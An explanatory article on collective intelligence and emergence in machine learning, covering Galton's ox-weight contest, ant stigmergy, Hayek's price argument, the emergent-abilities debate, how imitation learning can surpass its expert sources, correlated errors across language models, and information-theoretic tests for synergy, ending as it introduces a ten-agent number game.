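# Collective intelligence in machine learning systems without a central planner

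## What collective intelligence, emergence and the absence of a planner mean

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems better than its members do alone, either because they cooperate or because someone combines their separate judgements. Researchers have looked for it in juries, markets and insect colonies, and machine learning has added two possible examples. One is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the writing of millions of people. The other is many copies of such a model working on one problem with nobody in charge. Whether either counts as collective intelligence depends on the definition of the term. It also depends on emergence and the absence of a central planner, two ideas that usually come up in the same discussions. A central planner is one component that holds the goal, has information about the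 whole situation and assigns the others their actions.

### Three ways of combining what many know

Averaging is the simplest way to combine many people's judgments. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, and his *Vox Populi* (1907) reported a median of 1,207 lb for the 787 usable guesses and a true weight of 1,198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used his worksheets to correct the median to 1,208 lb and the ox's weight to 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave only later in reply to a letter, was also 1,197 lb.

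A little algebra shows how much of that was luck. Each guess is θ + b + eᵢ, where θ is the true weight, b is an error that everyone shares and eᵢ is a personal error that averages out to zero over many people. The mean of N guesses misses θ by b plus the average of the personal errors. If the personal errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, their average has a typical size of σ/√N. The 787 Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the average of their personal errors has a typical size of roughly 2 lb. Adding more people does not reduce b. The exact hit therefore involved a pound or two of luck, but more importantly, the competitors had almost no bias in common.

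"Better than its members" could also mean better than the typical member or better than the best one. Half the guesses fell below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb, so the mean was easily better than the typical guess. It only matched the best one, because a single competitor guessed 1,197 lb and won. The average is useful because nobody could have identified that person beforehand, but matching the best member is a smaller achievement than surpassing them. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most competitors in such contests know their business well, and Galton answered that some 800 people were too many to be mostly experts. If Perry-Coste was right, the contest is weak evidence of what untrained judges can do.

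Ants in a colony coordinate without a central organiser through stigmergy, in which the marks one animal leaves in the environment change what the next one does. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the concept in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999) recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that earlier biologists were divided. Some held that a colony had its own laws, which explained how the insects in it behaved. Others held that each insect behaved as if it were alone and that observers were seeing coordination where there was none. Grassé's concept drew on both views, because each insect responds only to its immediate surroundings, which the other insects have altered through their work.

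*Behavior of real ants*, a web page from the Brussels research laboratory IRIDIA, explains the usual example, an ant trail blocked by an obstacle. Ants deposit pheromone, a scented chemical, as they walk, and they tend to prefer directions with more of it. When the obstacle appears, about half of them turn left and half turn right. Those on the shorter side get round sooner, so pheromone builds up faster there. More ants then choose that side and add to the pheromone, until almost all of them use it, even though no ant has measured either route. Evaporation also helps. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that on a long route the scent can evaporate before the next forager arrives, so the trail disappears.

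Experiments have complicated this account. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) gave colonies of the ant *Lasius niger* two paths of different length and compared the ants' behavior with mathematical models. The colonies chose the shorter path, but U-turns by individual ants contributed much more to the choice than trail laying in both directions. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) notes that in earlier laboratory work, colonies often failed to move their foragers when a better food source became available. In the paper's own experiments, crowding at the feeding sites kept the colony flexible. According to *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails*, colonies also struggle to switch to a shortcut that opens beside a busy trail, because the few ants that try it lay too little scent to compete with the old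 route. Stigmergy is much better at choosing between paths that start with equal scent than between an established trail and a new path.

Prices combine knowledge by compressing it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts on which an economy depends never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next month. Such knowledge goes out of date before any office could gather it. In his example, a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and users economise without knowing which has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then change too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek conceded that the adjustment is never perfect and works less well when prices are rigid. The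 tin market is a thought experiment in an argument against central planning, and he offered no measurements of how well real markets do this.

### Two senses of "no planner"

People who say that a system has no planner may mean that no part of it directs the others, or that no part of it, whether a mind, a memory or a line of text, describes the goal that the whole reaches. The three cases differ on this, and so do groups of agents. In machine learning, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop of observing, deciding and acting, often with tools and a memory.

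| System | Does one part direct the others? | Does any part represent the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors guessing the ox's weight | No | Yes, each of them tries to judge the weight |
| Ants on a trail | No | No, no ant needs to compare the routes |
| Buyers and sellers of tin | No | Each has aims of its own, but none aims at the overall allocation of tin |
| Agents that all read the same task, with no leader | No | Yes, each has the task in front of it as text |
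| Agents that take orders from a lead agent | Yes | Yes |

Hayek described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", so a market in his account has many planners but no director. The leaderless agents in the table are even less like the ants than people in a market are, because every agent can read what the group is supposed to achieve. Termites are at the opposite end, since, as Heylighen writes in *Stigmergy*, no termite oversees the building of the mound and none has a blueprint.

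It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a part of a system represents the goal, since a finished nest looks planned either way. Interfering with the construction helps. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment by Smith on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five fixed stages. After the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. A builder that represented the finished funnel would presumably have patched the hole. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel over it, on top of the first, because the hole matched the stimulus that normally starts the first stage.

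A system with no planner inside it may still have one outside. The organisers of the Plymouth show chose the question, and Galton did the arithmetic. Engineers play a similar part in machine learning when they define the task, choose what to reward or write the code that counts the votes.

### How a language model learns and writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token prediction, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights of the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss (lower is better), which is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token.

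The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. Each candidate token i has a score zᵢ, and its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at T = 1, a 62% chance at T = 2 and a chance above 99.99% at T = 0.1. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the top token, so repeated runs on one prompt give nearly identical answers.

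Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. A correct solution in mathematics might earn a reward even if nobody has ever written it down, so this stage can take a model away from imitation. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. The model uses its own earlier tokens to predict the next one, so the trace also serves as working memory.

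### Emergence as a shorter description that still predicts

Collective intelligence is about how well a group performs, whereas emergence is about how a system can be described. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes its definition of emergence from the study of complex systems. The minimum sign of emergence under this definition is a coarse-graining (replacing many small details with a few summary variables) that shortens the description of the system and still predicts what it will do.

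Their example is a fluid. A complete account of a gas or liquid would need the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, from which an engineer can predict the flow without looking at individual molecules. Let x be the detailed state of the system and y = f(x) the summary. The summary screens off the details if P(next y | y, x) = P(next y | y), which means that once y is known, further facts about x do not improve the prediction. In practice this holds only approximately, and how good the approximation has to be is a matter of judgement.

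Ant trails satisfy the definition fairly well. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes equations that track only how many ants go to each of two feeders and how fast ants leave the nest. At a low flow, the ants choose branches at random. As the flow grows, one trail forms, and when the food source becomes crowded, a second appears. The equations capture these changes without following any individual ant. Galton's mean reduces 787 numbers to one but can't be used to predict what the competitors will do next, so guessing the ox's weight is a case of collective intelligence with no meaningful emergence. Quartz shows emergence without collective intelligence. Its piezoelectricity, the property of producing a voltage under pressure, belongs to the atoms collectively, but the crystal doesn't solve problems.

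Krakauer and colleagues use the word emergence when at least some of five conditions hold. Growth in the number of parts may produce a new organisation that allows a simpler description (scaling), or a rapid change such as a phase transition may do so (criticality). The system may use compressed representations internally. It may find new basic elements in which to encode regularities (novel bases). Capabilities from one task may carry over to others (generalization). A related test is for synergy, which is present when several parts together carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone.

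It also matters where the order comes from. In what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence, complicated structure comes from many simple parts following simple rules, as in crystals and fluids. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complicated environment through evolution or learning. Language models belong to this second kind, and so do ants, since natural selection shaped the rules they follow. Claims of emergence need more evidence in these cases. Training adjusts each of a network's parameters individually towards behaviour its designers wanted, so an impressive output may be no more than what training put in. Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that language models are intelligent, therefore ask for evidence from inside the network. They want researchers to identify the summary variables on which it operates and show that these explain its behaviour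 without reference to individual weights.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In machine learning the word had meanwhile acquired another use. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They plotted test scores against the amount of computation that went into training. On many tasks the scores stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude and then rose steeply. Arithmetic became the best-known example. On three-digit addition, in figures that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. (Three points, with a thirteenfold gap between the last two, cannot show how sharp the rise really was.)

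A test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, helped make the idea persuasive. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' appendix.

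In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked in a paper title whether these abilities were "a mirage". They argued that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer has five tokens, that the test gives credit only if all five are right, and that the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The score is then p⁵, so a gradual improvement in p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 looks like a leap in the score, from 3% to 33% to 77%. Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they allowed that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

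Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that exact-match scoring can disguise small improvements. For six of the tasks, they showed that cross-entropy loss was already falling in small models whose scores had not changed. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly.

Du and colleagues tested that point in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They evaluated intermediate checkpoints of models in training on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, performance began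 to improve only once the loss on the training text had dropped below a threshold. They also plotted performance against loss instead of model size, and redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. So although some of the jumps reported in 2022 came from the scoring, at least a few also appear under other measures.

Neither result settles whether anything emerged in the sense used by Krakauer and colleagues. They point out that a program may do nothing useful until somebody adds its last control loop and then work at once, and nobody would call that emergence. A smooth curve is not evidence against emergence either, since fluid dynamics needs no sudden change to be a good description of many molecules. Deciding whether something emerged requires looking at how the parts are organised, not at the shape of a performance curve.

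### Four places to look for a collective

The first candidate is the training data, where the parts are people. These people wrote for their own purposes, mostly without thinking of a language model, and training combines their text into a single set of parameters. The result is somewhat like the average at Plymouth, because the probability of a next token depends on how different writers continued similar passages. An error that most of the writers share will survive training, as b does in the algebra above.

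Inside a network, the parts are the small computing units and the larger groups they form. Each unit works only on the numbers that reach it. The interesting question is whether the units become organized in a way that a shorter description can capture, or whether an accurate description must list millions of separate details.

A reasoning trace can contain something like a conversation, in which the model proposes a solution, raises an objection and answers it. The same parameters generate every voice, so it is doubtful that the voices are separate parts in any useful sense, and they may well share blind spots.

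Groups of agents most resemble the older examples. The agents run separately and either exchange messages or work on shared files. A file that one agent edits and another later reads works much like a pheromone trail. But the agents may be copies of one model, which matters for any method that relies on averaging. If 787 such copies had entered the Plymouth contest, each at a temperature near zero, Galton would have received nearly the same guess 787 times, and averaging the guesses would have done little to improve accuracy.

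## How training on many people's work can produce a model better than any of them

Unlike identical copies of one model, the people who wrote a language model's training data made different errors, so combining their work could cancel many of them out. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model trained only to imitate a set of experts scores higher than the best of them, which the paper calls transcendence. An expert here is anyone who produced training data, however weak. The result isn't obvious, because a model learns to predict what a person would write next, mistakes included, and one would expect a faithful imitation of mediocre chess players to play mediocre chess.

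### Imitation alone gives the average

Suppose that k experts produced the data. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses the output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). If every expert is equally likely to be the one who answers a given input, the data follow the mixture

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's predictions equal this mixture. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so in their analysis the model learns f̄ exactly.

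Now give every output a reward, and let R(f) be the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. A mixture earns the average of what its members earn:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned, which amounts to picking one of the experts at random for each move. Its expected reward is therefore an average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's (Proposition 1 of the paper).

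### Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote

Temperature changes the distribution after training has finished. If the score of each output is the logarithm of its probability, the temperature rule from the previous section becomes

p_T(y|x) = f̄(y|x)^(1/T) / Σ f̄(y′|x)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. At T = 1 this is just f̄. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to whichever output has the highest value in the mixture. (Zhang and colleagues write the rule with the probabilities themselves in the exponential, as exp(f̄/T). Their proofs need only the limit near zero, which is the same, but that version does not give back f̄ at T = 1.)

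If three experts each play the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise each make a different mistake, an equal mixture of the three gives the best move probability 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. Sampling at temperature T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The best move then has a weight of 0.16 and each mistake 0.04, so the probability of the best move rises to 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57. If all three experts make the same mistake, the mixture gives that mistake probability 0.6. The weights are then 0.16 and 0.36, and the probability of the best move falls to about 0.31.

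| Temperature | Chance of the best move, three different mistakes | Chance of the best move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.02 |
| Near 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |

Each of these experts plays a mistake more often than the best move, so lowering the temperature on a model of just one of them would make it play worse. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote, which is a slightly loose comparison. If each expert in the first case voted for one favourite move, three different mistakes would get one vote each and the best move would get none. The best move wins in the averaged model only because averaging keeps the experts' second choices, on which they agree.

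Proposition 2 shows that a model transcends its experts at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the mixture's most probable output would score higher than the best expert does. The next two propositions describe cases that meet this condition. Proposition 3 has one expert, who plays perfectly except for picking a random move with some fixed probability. The random moves are spread thinly over all the alternatives, so the best move remains the most probable and a low temperature recovers perfect play. A model can therefore transcend a single player whose errors are random noise, and a crowd whose errors cancel out behaves like that player.

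In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else, and the test covers at least two of the areas. Suppose there are ten experts and 30 legal moves, one of which is best. The nine experts who don't know the position each give every move a probability of 1/30, so the mixture gives 0.13 to the best move and 0.03 to each of the others. The best move is therefore the most likely, even though only one expert in ten knows it. But this depends heavily on the other nine having no preferences. If they all play one tempting blunder 20% of the time and guess otherwise, the blunder gets 0.18 and the best move about 0.12, and at a low temperature the model will always blunder.

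### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models learned to continue a written list of moves one character at a time. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

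At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000). They showed no such gain at a temperature of 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature.

The gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the first model had played at low temperature, sampled 100 alternatives to each of its moves at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

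They attribute the third model's result to a lack of diversity in its training data. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player with noise added, but a 1500 player is not a noisy 2000 player. They measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the least variety in the data with the highest cap. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three datasets, the common positions are mostly openings and endgames, and a wide spread of moves doesn't show that the players' errors are independent. A simpler explanation is that, since two of the models levelled off at about 1500, that may be as far as a network of this size can get from lists of moves, whatever the players' errors were like. Training a larger model with the same cap would help to separate the two explanations.

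Chess also does not fully fit the theory's assumption that every expert has an opinion on every input. After about move 15, most positions in the data occur only once, so there are no votes to count. The model has to treat similar positions as if they were the same, and the propositions do not cover how well it does that.

### Selecting the right expert and combining what experts know

Proposition 1 assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any input, but real writers choose their subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, the experts' errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, the model reproduces the answers of whoever knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single expert knows all of.

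Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each averages 60% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a model that imitates the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both. If they write equally about everything, it falls back to 60%. Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts a and b, transcendence of this kind requires

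E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_x(a) is the expected reward of a's answer to x, g(a|x) is the probability that text about x comes from a, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it.

They tested all three routes with invented facts, so that a model could not have been trained on them earlier. They took the structure of a database of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and used a template to generate sentences stating what each simulated expert believed. For denoising, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a small language model (GPT-2) answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed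 close to that of a single expert.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. Even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, accuracy came close to 100% if there were enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew. The researchers tested this tendency only near the top of its range, from 0.8 to 1 on a scale where 0 means that experts write about everything equally, and people on the internet may well keep less closely to what they know.

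Generalization proved much harder. One expert might know where a singer was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, while the test question asks for the mayor of the singer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 combined facts that each lay within one expert's area. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. Training on more varied phrasings raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step (the town, in the example), accuracy passed 60%. This turns the problem into selection, because each step is a fact that some expert knew.

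There is less evidence from ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the test supports denoising but not transcendence. They also say that denoising is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, which matters for whether a model is more than a summary of its sources.

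*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why training would favour a correct answer that is not in the majority. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct one 59% of the time, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance on the main set of texts. The proposed explanation is that minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to compressing the data, and a rule that produces correct answers takes less space to store than a list of unrelated errors. But errors that follow a rule also compress well, so if this explanation is right, training would not filter out a coherent false system.

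### Errors that people share

People often make the same mistakes because they make them for the same reasons. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model sampled at a low temperature will give it as the answer almost every time.

Models do not inherit every popular belief, though. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models believed such myths less than people did. Examples include the claims that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. The internet contains both these myths and refutations of them. Selection could explain the result if people who know the research write about these myths more than people who merely believe them. Later training that rewards accurate answers rather than imitation could also explain it. Neither would correct a misconception that experts share or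 that nobody has refuted.

### Errors that models share

Developers train their models on much of the same text, and measurements from the past two years suggest that differences in design do little to make the models' errors different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the models' correlation.

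A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If N voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they count as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent attempts, and at that correlation, adding more attempts can't raise the count above about 3.3. The three forecasting models count as roughly 1.2 independent models.

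In a benchmark on Colombian law, models that had the right answer were sometimes outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that gap is presumably due to weak models having as many votes as strong ones, but the pattern is close to the shared-mistake column in the table above.

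Sometimes no model has the right answer. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models fail on a fraction β of the questions, no method that chooses among their answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β. Chen found that all 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so average correlations can understate how often all the models fail together. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and its uncertainty range is 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

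Models can all get a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer. In an earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to just one of these, and 36 of them agreed on six more.

These correlations limit the benefit of voting among several running agents, and they also matter for training. When developers train a model on text that other models wrote, those models take the place of the experts in the mixture. If they make the same errors, adding more of them does very little to cancel those errors out.

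### Narrower outputs

A vote is useful when one answer is correct. When many answers are good, as with a poem or a slogan, a vote discards most of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests even when the temperature isn't low. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, at a temperature of 1. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

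In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the responses appeared to form two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They obtained responses from 43 of the original study's models and had another language model label the metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest used many different images. The responses were therefore concentrated around the river, but there was no sizable second cluster. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that they tested on newer models.

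Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. A revised version of their paper describes that comparison as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style, though some remains unexplained.

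Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The theory of transcendence makes this gap more important, because a model that only imitates should reproduce the variety of its sources at a temperature of 1. The sampling method in these tests also dropped the least probable tokens, which would narrow the results somewhat. Either people compare time to a river about as often as the models do, or something other than imitation, such as training on human preferences, has narrowed the models' output. Comparing that output with human responses would help to decide between these explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

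Changing the request worked better. For example, asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the responses more varied by several numerical measures. Among the responses that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

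## Testing whether the whole carries information that its parts lack

Correlated errors show how much the members of a group overlap, but not whether the group has information that no member has. A group can have both the overlap and the extra information, and partial information decomposition measures them separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose this method as the standard for judging claims of emergence. By their definition, a system's collective behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that none of them has alone, which is called synergy.

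### Splitting information into shared, separate and joint parts

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Someone who saw the coin land can give you 1 bit about the result, while a guess gives you 0 bits. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, and I(X₁,X₂;Y) is the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, together provide about a target Y.

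An older measure of interaction among three variables mixed up overlap and joint information, and it could come out negative, which is hard to interpret. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, instead divided the total into four parts that are never negative:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundancy, the information that either source provides on its own. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which only one of the sources provides. Syn is synergy, the information that the sources provide only together. A single source provides its unique part and the redundant part, so I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) compare the sources to a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant because you can still see it with one eye closed, but some information about depth is synergistic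 because it comes only from using both eyes.

Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin leaves even odds on the target, so each coin alone provides 0 bits. Both coins together determine the target, so they provide 1 bit. The redundant and unique parts must therefore be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. If both coins are instead copies of the target, either one provides the full bit and the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundancy. Losing one coin removes all the information in the first case but none in the second. Riedl and Rosas accordingly describe redundancy as robust and synergy as efficient but fragile.

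In these two cases the arithmetic allows only one answer. Usually it doesn't, because there are three equations for four unknowns, and somebody has to define one of the four parts to fix the others. A common choice is minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative source provides:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

Williams and Beer's own measure takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averages. The choice of definition affects the result even for a simple target, such as one that is 1 only if both coins land heads. Together the coins provide 0.81 bits about this target, and each alone provides 0.31. Minimum mutual information divides the 0.81 bits into 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a stricter definition, which counts as synergy only what one could reveal about the target without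 revealing anything about either coin, and it gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

### Three tests for emergence over time

To test for emergence, researchers usually choose the system's own future as the target. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a row of zeros and ones that changes at random at every step, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) usually stays the same. The parity of the whole row is a good guide to its parity at the next step, but no single digit helps to predict the next parity or any of the next digits.

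Riedl and Rosas set out three tests that build on this theory. Emergence capacity is the simplest to apply, because the researcher doesn't have to choose a summary variable such as parity. For each pair of parts, it measures the synergy that their present states carry about their joint future state. The system's score is the median over all pairs. This test can't detect synergy that needs three or more parts.

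The unique information criterion starts from a summary variable V, such as the parity of the row or the centre of a flock of birds. V is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no individual part does:

Un(V_t; X_{t+ℓ} | X_t) > 0

Here X_t is the state of all the parts at time t, and ℓ is the number of steps ahead. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous of the three, but it requires the full statistics of the parts, which takes far more data than most studies have.

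The practical criterion avoids that problem by looking at the parts one at a time:

Ψ_ℓ(V) = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ})

The first term measures how well the summary variable predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each of the n parts predicts that same future. A positive Ψ means that the summary variable predicts more than the sum of the parts' separate contributions. Parity does this in the row of digits, where every term in the sum is zero.

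Redundancy can push Ψ below zero even when there is synergy, so a negative score is inconclusive. Information that all the parts share should be subtracted once, but the formula subtracts it once for each of the n parts. Suppose V carries 3 bits about its own future. Two are synergy, and each of ten parts also carries the third. Then Ψ = 3 − 10 = −7.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back the excess. For information shared by all the parts, the correction is n − 1 times the redundancy. They tested it on a simulation of ten flocking birds, with the centre of the flock as V. When the birds made no effort to avoid each other and circled in a rigid formation, the correction raised Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. In films of real schools of ten fish, it raised Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98. The fish shared only about 0.11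 units of information, but the original formula had subtracted it nine extra times. Unlike the original Ψ, the corrected one depends on how redundancy is defined. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which Riedl and Rosas describe as an upper bound on redundancy, so the corrected scores may be too high. With the full correction, the rigid flock scored above the looser, more lifelike one, reversing the original ranking.

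A positive score doesn't show that the parts interact. If someone tosses two coins and leaves them on a table, the number of heads determines the number of heads a minute later, which provides 1.5 bits of information. Each coin alone provides 0.5 bits about that later number, so Ψ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, although the coins don't affect each other. They also pass the emergence capacity test, with 1 bit of synergy under both minimum mutual information and Williams and Beer's measure. The formulas are working as intended, because the number of heads contains information that neither coin contains. To show that the parts interact, a researcher has to compare the system with one whose parts each behave the same way individually but don't affect each other.

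### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the tests to groups of ten agents playing a game that researchers had earlier used with people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the group's size or one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

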